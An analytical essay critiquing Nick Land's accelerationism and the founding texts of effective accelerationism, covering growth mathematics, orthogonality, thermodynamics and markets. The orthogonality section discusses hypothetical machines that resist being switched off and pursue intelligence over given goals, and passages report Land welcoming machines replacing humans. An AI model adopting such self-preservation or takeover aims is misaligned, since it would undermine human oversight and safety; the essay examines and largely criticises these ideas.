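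Land borrows a comparison from the roboticist Hans Moravec to explain how people could be temporary. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves. In his account, carbon molecules at first relied on the crystals, then did more and more of the copying, and finally no longer needed them. Moravec thought machines were starting to take over from human bodies in the same way.

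Cairns-Smith's idea shows how a builder can lose out to what it has helped to build, but it is still speculative, and biology offers other precedents. Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into other cells well over a billion years ago. Neither partner has replaced the other, but mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone, so anyone who wants humanity to stay in charge won't find the example comforting.

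In "Meltdown", which he presented at a Warwick conference in 1994, Land turned the idea into a history of the world. In his account, rational calculation and ocean trade began to speed each other up during the Renaissance and have been dissolving the social order ever since, while governments try and fail to control the process. Eventually "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". He predicted that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

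Land's cyborg imagery rests on an ordinary economic mechanism. A company counts human work as a cost. Any machine that does the same work for less raises profits, so companies break jobs into simpler steps and hand them to machines one by one. This doesn't require anyone to dislike workers. Owners are under pressure too, because one who spends the profits on luxuries will fall behind one who reinvests them. Land concludes that capital keeps its human features only while it is underdeveloped, and that "Man" is a "drag" for it to overcome.

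This is the most persuasive part of Land's case because it relies only on competition. But people own the companies and make and enforce property laws, so he has to explain why they would lose both powers. He again appeals to competition, arguing that money leaves countries that restrain it and that states trying to keep up have to relax their controls. This argument holds only as long as governments fail to cooperate. From the 1940s to the 1970s, most rich countries restricted the movement of money across their borders, and they grew quickly.

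"Meltdown" also contains a good guess about AI. In 1994, many researchers still hoped to build intelligent machines from hand-written rules, but Land expected more from "connectionist" AI, which learns through networks of simple units. He called it "explosive and opportunistic" and thought nobody would be able to predict its behavior. Networks of this kind did become the dominant approach, though the dates he predicted were less accurate.

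### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

According to "Meltdown", culture passes through "compression thresholds" in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap between dates halves each time, from 256 years to one. If the halving continued, the gaps after 2011 would add up to one year, so an infinite number of thresholds would have to occur before 2012.

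Land calls this a "logistic curve", and Other Life's *Logistically Accelerating Techno-Economic Interactivity Crumbles Social Order* (2022) reads a similar phrase in the same essay in the usual mathematical sense. But a logistic curve is S-shaped. It describes something like bacteria in a flask, which multiply quickly and then level off as the food runs out. Land's dates describe growth that never levels off. Two lines of mathematics separate it from ordinary exponential growth:

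Exponential: dx/dt = ax, so x(t) = x₀e^(at)

Infinite in finite time: dx/dt = ax², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − ax₀t)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, x₀ is its size at the start, t is time and a is a constant. In the exponential case, the percentage growth rate never changes. When growth is proportional to x², the percentage rate rises in proportion to x, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(ax₀).

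If both quantities start out growing at 2% a year, the exponential one doubles every 35 years and is finite at every date. The hyperbolic one doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25, and is infinite after 50. Land never specifies what doubles at each of his dates, but any quantity x that did would follow this second pattern exactly, with x proportional to 1/(2012 − t).

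Positive feedback alone produces only exponential growth. A savings account has positive feedback, because the interest earns interest, but its balance never becomes infinite in a finite time. For growth to do that, the feedback itself must keep getting stronger. This is possible for a while. A larger economy can support more inventors, whose inventions raise the growth rate, and an AI might get better at improving AI.

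But such mechanisms can stop. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of nearly this kind to the past two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive, because the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as families became smaller.

Land's argument that people lose control doesn't require infinite growth. If machine output began at a hundredth of human output and grew by 30% a year while human output stayed level, it would overtake human output in about 18 years and be a hundred times larger in about 35. Output isn't the same as power, but a gap that large would make it hard for people to keep control.

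His later claim that we are running out of time to think does require growth faster than exponential. If growth is exponential, a parliament that takes five years to pass a law always faces the same percentage change in that time. It faces a larger change only if the doubling time shrinks. The doubling time can keep shrinking without x becoming infinite at any finite time, as happens when dx/dt = ax ln x and x starts above one. Land could therefore drop the singularity and keep the time pressure, but he would have to show that the doubling time is shrinking, and he offers no measurements.

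### Means that become ends

By the 2010s Land was writing more plainly. In *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014), he defines acceleration as the way capital accumulation is structured in time. He builds on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought of capital as a productive detour. A fisher who stops fishing for a week to weave a net eats less that week but catches more afterwards. Saving and toolmaking are the same act here, so Land treats economics and technology as a single "techonomic" process.

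The title is his word for what happens to purposes in this process. A fisher weaves nets in order to eat, but Land thinks that in a society that keeps reinvesting, people end up eating in order to weave nets. He lists intelligence, complexity and the dissipation of free energy among the things that rise as this happens, though he gives no thermodynamic argument. Diffractions Collective objects that Land dismisses every fixed purpose as something modernity has overrun, then gives modernity an inexorable direction of its own. He could reply that a direction is not a purpose, since a river runs downhill without having a purpose. But nobody has a duty to help a river run downhill, so this reply leaves him with no reason for anyone to help capital grow.

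*A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (May 2017) is the easiest place to start reading Land. His example of negative feedback is the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast. He thinks all equilibrium models of complex systems work this way. By contrast, he sees modernity as positive feedback: commerce pays for industry, industry enlarges commerce, and the circuit "grows in order to grow". In his view, humanity is the "temporary host" of this process and never controls it.

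Land's argument that capital is intelligent also depends on markets solving problems, because self-reinforcing growth alone isn't intelligence. A forest fire feeds itself, and so does a housing bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a famous example of how markets solve problems. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. If intelligence only means solving problems, then markets have some intelligence.

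A market that develops with nobody in charge may still need people. Languages also develop this way, and they die with their last speakers. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on Land's idea of capital, grants that he follows real tendencies in capitalism, but finds contradictions in his account that make it reasonable to doubt capital's break from human subjects. It also sets the climate crisis against his vision of a destined singularity. Machines that could design, buy and sell for themselves would make the break easier to imagine, though much would then depend on the machines' goals.

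### The dispute over orthogonality

Discussions of that question usually start with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

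Land attacked the orthogonality thesis in his blog post "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He begins with a point his opponents accept. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that machines with very different goals would share many subsidiary aims. For example, a machine built to make paperclips can't make them if somebody switches it off, and it will make more if it has more energy and can think better.

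Land claims that these drives are the only real purposes. In his view, every final value in nature began as a useful means that grew out of proportion. Better thinking helps with every other means, so he concludes that a mind that keeps improving itself will come to value intelligence above any goal it was given.

One objection to Land is that a useful means need not become a final end. A mother saving for her daughter's operation may think about money all day for a year and then spend it all without regret. Likewise, a machine built to make paperclips could work for a thousand years on making itself more intelligent before it turned everything within reach into paperclips. Bostrom adds that keeping a goal helps to achieve it, since such a machine could predict that it would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed. So one of the drives Land relies on would stop the means from replacing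 the original goal, contrary to his conclusion.

Means sometimes turn into ends. Misers love money they will never spend, and people who use contraception still enjoy sex. Evolution favored animals whose appetites usually led to offspring, and the appetites stayed when circumstances changed. Our ancestors did not start with the goal of having many descendants and then reason their way to a different one. Training might shape a machine's aims in a similarly indirect way, and the machine could then come to pursue some useful thing for its own sake. Land gives no reason why that thing would always be intelligence.

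Land has a better argument if many machines compete, because looking after people then seems to be a disadvantage. One machine economy might reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its gains on looking after people and so grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a millennium.

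However, a machine whose goal was to help people could reinvest everything for a thousand years and help them afterwards. Until it began spending, it would grow just as fast as a machine that valued only intelligence, so competition would not favour either one. If the competition ended, perhaps because one machine had won, the winner could pursue whatever goal it had started with. But the machine that meant to help people might never do so if the competition went on forever. Land's argument therefore depends on competition never ending, which is a much stronger assumption than that intelligence is useful.

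Even then, Land and Bostrom could both be right, because Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, while Land's argument, at its best, is about which minds would win. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical idealizations and as physical machines. Superintelligent paperclip machines could be possible in this sense and still all be wiped out by competition.

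In another post, Land considers a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it is self-defeating, because there is nothing we should trust more than intelligence to tell us what is right. Critics have answered that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what would count as corrupting his values. He can also trust thought and still have good reason to hesitate over the pill. Someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument can say what persuaded her, but a pill might alter her values the way a head injury does, and leave her more intelligent but crueler.

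### Whether Land welcomes the outcome

Land plainly forecasts the end of human control. People who fear a machine with only Omohundro's drives tend to reply that it would kill us. Land rightly says this is no objection to his forecast, just as astronomers don't revise their forecast for the Sun because it will burn up the Earth. It is harder to say whether he welcomes the end of human control, since he mocks the idea that anyone's approval matters. But unlike the astronomers, he does cheer for what he predicts. In "Circuitries" (1992) he writes that humanity "recedes like a loathsome dream". "Machinic Desire" calls for "ever more uninhibited marketization", and in 2017 he wrote that the point of analyzing capitalism is "to do more of it".

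Land both predicts this process and welcomes it, but his prediction gives no reason to welcome it. Encouraging the process achieves nothing if nobody can stop it. If people can slow it down, they need to know whether they should, and Land offers them little beyond his trust in intelligence.

Land accepts the ranking claim. Unlike Verdon, he doesn't need the harmony claim, because he never expected people and machines to get along. He would presumably take the machines if offered Hsu's choice. Le (2026), in *The no-human future*, distinguishes him on similar grounds from terrorists and technology entrepreneurs, who both see accelerationism as a weapon they can use. Land instead describes a process that uses people, among other things.

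### Noys and the left accelerationists

The British theorist Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, gave it its name in 2010, when he applied the term to French writers of the 1970s, including Deleuze and Guattari. He accused them of a politics in which capitalism will dissolve itself if radicals push it harder, so that "the worse the better". In *Malign Velocities* (2014) he extended the criticism to Land and the CCRU, whose excitement about speed he treats as a fantasy. Most workers experience machines as boredom, injury or lost wages, and a theory that invites them to merge with the machine offers excitement instead of a remedy. This is a good reason not to want acceleration, but it doesn't show that Land is wrong about where acceleration leads. The slow growth of productivity in rich countries since the 1970s is a stronger objection to that part of his account.

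Other left-wing writers wanted to keep accelerating, but toward a different future. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* in 2013. They begin with the breakdown of the climate and argue that today's free-market capitalism cannot produce a truly modern future. They think a left that wants such a future should take over the technology that capitalism has built, and use automation and economic planning to free people from drudgery. Because the machines would serve human ends, their position is much closer to techno-optimism than to Land's, apart from its hostility to markets. In an essay published by e-flux, Williams wrote that others had already superseded Land's ideas about what to accelerate.

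Land replied in 2017 that nobody can separate technological acceleration from capitalism. Anything that reliably feeds acceleration, he wrote, "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes his claim true by definition. In the 1960s the US Defense Department paid for the computer network that grew into the internet, which has accelerated many things. If Land counts the Defense Department as capital, then capital includes governments that pursue public aims, and he has given the left no reason to give up on running one. His stronger objection is that planners would slow the process down whenever it hurt people. Williams and Srnicek could accept that, because they want acceleration for people's benefit.

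### Land's far-right politics

Land's politics have changed a great deal. In a 1988 essay, he blamed nationalism and patriarchy for holding back capitalism's power to mix the world's peoples. He compared the global order to apartheid and looked to militant feminism to overthrow it.

In 2012 Land wrote *The Dark Enlightenment*, an essay series that became a founding text of neoreaction, a far-right movement that rejects democracy and equality. He took up the blogger Curtis Yarvin's proposal that states should operate like companies, with a chief executive and residents who can leave but cannot vote. He has also written sympathetically about "human biodiversity", a label for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, and about what he calls "hyper-racism". In 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, where he had been teaching, cut ties with him over tweets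 about Muslims and immigrants. McKenzie Wark, in Verso's *On Nick Land*, is interested mainly in his early work and reads him for symptoms of his time.

Most of Land's arguments about capital don't depend on his political views. He described the feedback between commerce and technology, and the replacement of workers by machines, almost two decades before *The Dark Enlightenment*, and a socialist can accept both descriptions. His case against orthogonality doesn't rely on the idea that a chief executive should replace parliament, and his racial views add nothing to his account of capital.

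Land's objection to democracy depends on his view of growth more than the reverse. He thinks voters consume what could have gone into growth, which is a fault only if growth matters more than what the voters want. He also has to assume that democracies hold technology back, although many of the leading AI companies were built in the United States. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher whom Land influenced, grants in Triple Ampersand (2025) that majorities can be stupid and that public participation can be an empty ceremony, but he thinks Land turns these failures into a craving to be exempt from democracy altogether.

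Land calls neoreaction Social Darwinist, by which he means that ruthless selection produced everything of value and that humans have no special protection from it. His argument against orthogonality shares the premise about selection, which it treats as the source of every purpose. But how a value arose doesn't settle whether to keep it. Parents' love for their children spread because it helped genes survive, and few parents would give it up if they learned that something else now spreads faster.

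## The founding texts of effective accelerationism, 2022

By 2022 Twitter had small groups of accelerationists who called themselves left/acc, right/acc and u/acc (for "unconditional"). Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the e/acc label to 31 May of that year, when a user called jayden tweeted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged three others, swarthy, bayeslord and Beff Jezos. Swarthy replied with the name, a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could destroy humanity. The next day Jezos tweeted that e/acc is what you get when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to control AI.

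Other Twitter users were often puzzled or hostile. The New Atlantis quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers". Jezos has admitted that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

Verdon also had a serious motive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he recalls that pessimism about technology was spreading online around the start of 2022. He called it "hyperstitious", after Land's word for a fiction that makes itself come true, and wanted to spread optimism in the same way. In *The Automation Race*, Roose quotes Verdon's summary of the plan: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

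Verdon tells Fridman that the laws of physics make a better future statistically likely, and that people make it likelier by believing in it. He could be right about the effect of belief even if he is wrong about the physics, just as a football team may play better because it wrongly thinks it is the favorite.

### The first newsletter post

Swarthy published a longer definition on 31 May, as a list of short numbered points mixed with tweets and quotations. It quotes Land's 2017 introduction, where he calls accelerationism "simply the self-awareness of capitalism", and a 2018 tweet by Elon Musk, who wanted to preserve "the light of consciousness" by settling other planets. Swarthy adopts Musk's phrase and makes preserving that light humanity's overarching goal.

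Swarthy then writes that technology and markets are gaining power and that "This force cannot be stopped." Yet he later writes, in capitals, "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW", and then defines e/acc as an attempt to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", so that new kinds of consciousness can flourish. Encouraging an unstoppable process achieves nothing, a problem Land also had. The points fit together better if the force will certainly continue but people can still influence where it leads. Swarthy does write that whoever first controls the settings of AI will have "immense agency over the future of consciousness". But then how those people choose the settings matters a great deal, and going faster gives them less time to choose well.

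Swarthy also argues that more powerful technology makes it easier to wipe out all conscious life in our part of the universe, but that trying to stall progress "isn't risk free" either. Both points are true. A world that stopped all research today would keep its nuclear weapons and have no new vaccine for the next pandemic. To decide whether to speed up, we would have to compare the two risks, which is much harder than pointing out that both exist.

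In their 2022 manifesto, as quoted by Roose, the founders promised to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness" and to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". This could mean that the new lifeforms would live alongside us or that they would replace us.

### The July notes in ten steps

On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they describe as quickly put together. It is the fullest early statement of the movement's reasoning. The argument goes roughly as follows, with each step's type and the claim it supports in brackets.

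1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of it, and to preserve and copy itself. This is dissipative adaptation, and because of it the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. (Physics; the growth claim.)
2. Evolution is a special case, because more copies use up free energy faster. (Biology; the growth claim.)
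3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation. It lets living things notice patterns that help them find resources. (Biology; the growth claim.)
4. An intelligence becomes conscious once it passes some threshold of scale and complexity. (Biology, and a forecast in the case of machines; substrate neutrality.)
5. States and companies are "meta-organisms", wholes that emerge from many agents, and under capitalism they compete for resources. (Economics; the growth claim.)
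6. Capitalism is a form of intelligence, because competition sends resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization. (Economics; the growth claim, and also the harmony claim if whatever is useful to civilization is good for people.)
7. Nobody can steer such a system well from the top, so governments should let markets find the uses of a new technology. (Economics, ending in a recommendation; the harmony claim.)
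8. Adaptation is heading for a limit, the technocapital singularity, and e/acc aims to bring it sooner. (A forecast and a value; the forecast supports the growth claim.)
9. People should follow the "will of the universe" towards greater and smarter civilizations that find and use more free energy. (Value; it leans towards the ranking claim.)
10. Intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars, and e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology anyway. (A forecast and a value; substrate neutrality and a little more.)

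Jezos and bayeslord link the steps of their argument with words such as "hence" and "byproduct", but most of the steps don't follow from the ones before. Hayek defended markets without using thermodynamics, so a reader can reject the physics and still accept the economics. A physicist could also accept the claims about dissipation and still favor state ownership of industry.

### Testing the physics and biology

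For the first step, Jezos and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". They have conflated the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks theorem and the older fluctuation-dissipation theorem. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem relates how much something jitters when left alone to how it responds to a gentle push. For example, a speck of dust that jitters widely in water will also drift quickly when pulled lightly.

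These results are related. If the work done in repeated pulls on a molecule follows a bell curve, Jarzynski's equality implies

⟨W⟩ − ΔF = σ²/2kT

The left side is the average work lost as heat, and σ is the standard deviation of the work. If σ is 2 kT, the average loss is also 2 kT.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats the theorem as name-dropping, meant to impress people who trust anything that sounds scientific. The muddled name matters less than the fact that none of the results supports the step. Even England's theory gives energy capture an exponential advantage only if much else is equal. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) mostly agrees with following the will of the universe, but says that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

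Verdon gives a simpler reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which is that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass. He is right. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, while the natural radioactivity of a granite boulder of the same weight produces less than a millionth of a watt. This shows that life uses a lot of energy, but not that matter tends to come alive. After nearly four billion years of life, living things still make up less than a billionth of the Earth's mass.

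The biological steps have a similar weakness. Jezos and bayeslord expect higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding resources, but intelligence also uses resources. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and takes about 20% of its energy at rest. A young sea squirt has a simple brain while it swims looking for a place to live, then breaks most of it down after attaching itself to a rock. Evolution favors more intelligence where it brings in more resources than it uses, and for most organisms it apparently doesn't.

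Jezos and bayeslord call the arrival of consciousness "a simple phase transition", like water turning to ice. Physicists can measure water's temperature and say when it will freeze, but Jezos and bayeslord offer no way to measure a mind and no point at which it would become conscious, so this step in their argument is a guess.

The description of capitalism is more plausible, because competition often rewards companies for being useful. But it rewards them for being useful to whoever pays. Suppose a factory makes a profit of $1 million a year, and its waste does $3 million of damage a year to fisheries downstream. Unless the owners have to pay for the damage, the factory will attract investment and grow, although it makes society $2 million poorer each year. Economists call such damage an externality.

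*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds e/acc's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology, and objects to managing 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. The system's age is a weak objection, since an old institution may still work well. A stronger one is that the prices guiding everyone else's decisions don't reflect the harm done by the factory.

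### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and bayeslord write that the advantage of markets over top-down control is a "byproduct" of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published this theorem in 1930. Fitness here means how many offspring an individual leaves. For types that breed true in an unchanging environment, the theorem takes a simple form:

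Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average fitness and Δw̄ is its change over one generation. Var(w) is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance from w̄. Fisher's full version counts only the part of the variance that offspring reliably inherit, and only the part of the change that comes from natural selection.

Suppose two equally common types have fitness 1.0 and 1.2. The average is 1.1, and each type is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.01. The theorem predicts that average fitness will rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. If there are 100 individuals of each type, they leave 100 and 120 offspring. The offspring's average fitness is (100 × 1.0 + 120 × 1.2)/220, or about 1.109, as predicted.

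If everyone had fitness 1.1, the variance would be zero and selection would change nothing. Jezos and bayeslord are right that a system needs differences to improve by selection, but wrong that this favors markets over governments, partly because selection reduces those differences. After 20 generations, the fitter type makes up about 97% of the population and average fitness is rising by less than 0.001 per generation. Variance also falls when one company drives out its rivals, and a government that breaks up the resulting monopoly may increase it.

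A planner can use variance too. Fisher worked at an agricultural research station, and a farmer who decides which cows may breed controls breeding from the top. The farmer also needs cows that differ, but that isn't a reason to let them choose their own mates.

The theorem also leaves out changes in the environment. Suppose the type with fitness 1.2 has a thin coat, and after one generation the winters become so cold that its fitness falls to 0.8, while the other type stays at 1.0. Average fitness drops from 1.109 to 0.891, a loss more than 20 times as large as the gain from selection. Jezos and bayeslord could fairly reply that this is why variance matters. If the thin-coated type had already taken over, the population would shrink by a fifth every generation and have no hardier type to replace it. This is a good argument for keeping alternatives alive as insurance, but it doesn't depend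 on Fisher's theorem.

Like other insurance, variance has a downside. A population in which everyone had fitness 1.2 from the start would never improve, yet it would do better than the mixed population in every generation. Governments hold all airlines to the same safety standards, which reduces the variance between them. Without those standards, some airlines would skimp on maintenance, and average safety might improve quickly as the worst airlines crashed and went out of business, but most passengers would rather have the standards. The downside is even greater if one failure can destroy everything else. If one badly designed AI killed everyone, there would be no next generation in which better designs could spread.

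Fitness is also different from welfare. Chickens are the most numerous birds in the world because people breed them for meat and eggs, and many of them live miserably in crowded sheds. For a company, the closest equivalent to fitness is its growth rate. If each company keeps growing at its own steady rate, Fisher's arithmetic implies that the fastest growers will make up more and more of the economy, even if some of them sell harmful products such as cigarettes.

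### The case against central control

Jezos and bayeslord have a much better argument that doesn't depend on Fisher. They point out that a government never sees the whole of society, and that information loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everybody would have to reduce what it saw to a model simple enough for officials to understand. A mistake or a corrupt person at the top can also damage everything below.

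Hayek made an even stronger case in 1945. Much of the knowledge an economy needs never gets into a report, because people can act on it without being able to write it down. A shopkeeper has a feeling for what customers will want next week, and a mechanic can hear that a machine is about to fail. Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something, so a planner can't collect it in advance, no matter how honest the officials or how fast the computers are.

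What Jezos and bayeslord describe has happened before, with terrible results. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials under pressure to report success claimed a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain based on such claims, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. In the Soviet Union, Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and biologists could not openly teach it from 1948 until about 1964. Lysenko's error would have done far less harm if the country had had many independent universities and seed companies.

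These are reasons not to plan an entire economy, but they are much weaker against a particular rule, which requires far less knowledge. A government that bans lead in petrol doesn't need to know where anyone is driving. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that laws against poisonous substances and limits on working hours are compatible with competition, and he recognized that owners don't bear all the harm from their factories' smoke. Jezos and bayeslord object to "over-regulating", which leaves room for some regulation, but they give no way to tell how much is too much.

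The founding texts also overstate how hard it is to control a complex system. One criticism in them is that officials rely on models that are too simple. But engineers use fairly simple models to fly some fighter jets that are unstable by design, correcting the controls many times a second. Parliaments react much more slowly, so the example doesn't show that they govern well, but it suggests that correcting mistakes faster might work better for governments than giving up control.

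Large companies also count against the argument. Managers direct the work in these companies, some of which employ more than a million people. If control from the top always failed, competition would have eliminated them long ago. Jezos and bayeslord might answer that a badly run company loses its customers, while a badly run ministry can survive for decades. That is a good point, but it supports accountability, which voters and courts can also provide.

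If society is as unpredictable as they think, the effects of going as fast as possible should be as hard to foresee as the effects of a regulation. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) raises this problem against accelerationists who expect a superintelligence to build safety margins into its own growth. The superintelligence would have to base those margins on past experience, and a planet running close to its limits would have little room to absorb something unprecedented. The paper doesn't recommend standing still, because it regards stagnation as dangerous too.

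Jezos and bayeslord's best reply is that a decentralized system doesn't need to foresee anything, because it tries many things and drops those that fail. This works well for restaurants, but it would work for advanced AI only if people survived the failures, and Hayek's argument can't show that they would.

### What the founders took from Land and what they changed

In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord credit Land with viewing capitalism as a form of intelligence. They also use his phrase "technocapital singularity", and swarthy's post mentions Deleuze and Guattari's deterritorialization. Like Land, they describe a process that is much older than any person in it and will outlast them.

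But Jezos and bayeslord reverse Land's account of the relationship between capital and civilization. They think capitalism finds energy and uses it for the "maintenance and growth of civilization", whereas Land thinks civilization is only a host for capital. Their view is far more reassuring, but they assume that companies prosper because they are useful to civilization, which the polluting factory shows isn't always true.

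The founding texts also present consciousness as valuable. Land shows little interest in whether the machines that replace us will feel anything, whereas swarthy treats consciousness as the purpose. By that standard, a galaxy full of intelligent machines with no experiences would be a failure. The July notes obscure the distinction between intelligence and consciousness by writing "consciousness/intelligence", as if the two were the same, and by predicting that they will occur together.

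Unlike Land, the founders care about winning people over. Swarthy insists that people can affect what happens, and Jezos ended his announcement with the hope that others would join. They also try to give the process a basis in thermodynamics, which Land never did.

The July notes contain neither Land's racial views nor his attack on democracy. They come closest to his politics in a footnote praising "network states", the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's idea for online communities that would acquire territory and govern themselves. Jezos and bayeslord imagine many of these states competing for members and capital. This resembles Yarvin's proposal for states that compete for residents, except that Yarvin recommends one form of government for all of them, while Jezos and bayeslord expect several forms to succeed.

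### How close they come to the ranking claim

Jezos and bayeslord never write that growth matters more than human survival, or describe a case in which someone would have to choose between them, but they come close in several passages. They want to follow the will of the universe towards "greater and smarter civilizations", without saying that humans must be part of them. They also write that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe would find it "counter-productive" to stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". That sentence begins with "if", so it doesn't commit them to the goal, though they clearly share it. Leaving the human form could also mean moving human minds into machines, which many people would count as survival.

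Their comparison with evolution comes closest. "If every species in our evolutionary tree was scared of evolutionary forks from itself", they write, our own intelligence and civilization would never have emerged. Both branches can survive a fork, as those of humans and chimpanzees have for more than six million years. But all the other human species have died out, including the Neanderthals, who shared Europe with our ancestors for thousands of years. A Neanderthal would have had good reason to fear the newcomers, even though our civilization came later.

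The founders want to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", but their list of goals includes neither human survival nor human happiness. If conscious machines spread to the stars after the last human died, the founders would have achieved everything they set out to do in July 2022. They may have taken human survival for granted, though they had an obvious reason to mention it, since they were replying to opponents who feared human extinction.

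At least one early follower seems to have drawn the harsher conclusion. In October 2022, a Twitter user called Daniel, quoted by Know Your Meme, described meeting an "e/acc guy" who said the point was "letting the robots win and murder us and explore the galaxy without us". The tweet is secondhand and mocking, so the man may have put it more gently or been joking.

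## The dispute over deriving values from physics, 2022 to 2026

The founders of e/acc, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, look to physics for a reason to hope that machines will prevail over humans. Even if matter everywhere tends to capture more energy and become more intelligent, as they claim, people would still have to decide whether to help it do so. Jezos and bayeslord tell them to follow the "will of the universe".

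Jezos and bayeslord change their wording in the July 2022 notes when they begin to give advice. In the first steps, matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy. In the passage about the will of the universe, future civilizations convert it to "utility". Physicists measure entropy in joules per kelvin, but Jezos and bayeslord never define utility, which usually means usefulness to somebody.

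### Hume's gap and Huxley's garden

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about this kind of change in the 1740 volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He had noticed that writers on morality would reason about what is the case, then begin to say what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. For example, the fact that smoking causes cancer gives a smoker no reason to stop unless she wants to avoid cancer or has some duty to. The argument works once that premise is added, but the premise is about values, and research on lungs could not establish it.

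E/acc's missing premise would be that people should help along whatever the universe tends towards. Hardly anyone accepts this as a general rule. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and people fought that tendency as soon as they knew how. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, uses infant death to make the same point. It adds that someone thrown out of an airplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if we can choose whether to follow a tendency of nature, that tendency can't be very strong.

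Verdon made a similar jump from "is" to "ought" in his July 2026 interview with Hsu. When discussing people who want to live forever, he said that if immortality were evolutionarily optimal, we would already be immortal. Biologists mostly explain aging by the weakness of natural selection late in life, after animals have had most of their offspring. But the reason we age doesn't determine whether we should accept it. Verdon doesn't think we should accept all of it, since he also hopes AI will help people live much longer.

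The biologist T. H. Huxley, a combative defender of Darwin, took up the problem in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries thought that evolution makes things better and that societies should copy its methods. Huxley answered that the "fittest" are only the ones that suit the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. He concluded that moral progress depends on "combating" evolution by struggle, which he called the cosmic process.

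A year later Huxley added the example of a garden. Weeds would beat the gardener's plants in an open contest, so the gardener pulls up the weeds and changes the conditions. Critics objected that evolution produced gardeners too, and Huxley agreed. But a common origin doesn't make the weeds as good as the roses, and that is enough to show that people need some standard other than evolution to decide when to resist it. It doesn't show that they must always resist it.

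Verdon behaves like Huxley's gardener when he talks about Mars. He tells Hsu that there are two ways to adapt people to the planet. Settlers could have millions or billions of children there and let most of them suffer and die until a few were suited to it, or scientists could work out the right genes first. The first is how natural selection has always worked. Both would produce people who thrive on Mars, but Verdon prefers the second.

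### Whether growth-loving values will outlast the others

"Accelerate or die" is Verdon's main answer to people who would rather keep things as they are. He tells Hsu that accelerationists have a "literal evolutionary advantage" because they build useful things, earn money and status for it, and so spread their ideas and genes. In his view, someone who retreats to a bunker for fear of AI no longer contributes to the gene pool or the culture.

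As a claim about genes, this looks wrong. Hsu jokes in the same interview that people who don't like progress can join the Amish, who avoid much modern technology. The Amish population of North America grew from about 180,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2025, mostly because Amish families are large, while most rich countries have birth rates below replacement level. Verdon could reply that the Amish depend on the protection of a technological state and have little influence on anyone else. Both points are true, but they would mean that the advantage he has in mind isn't literally evolutionary.

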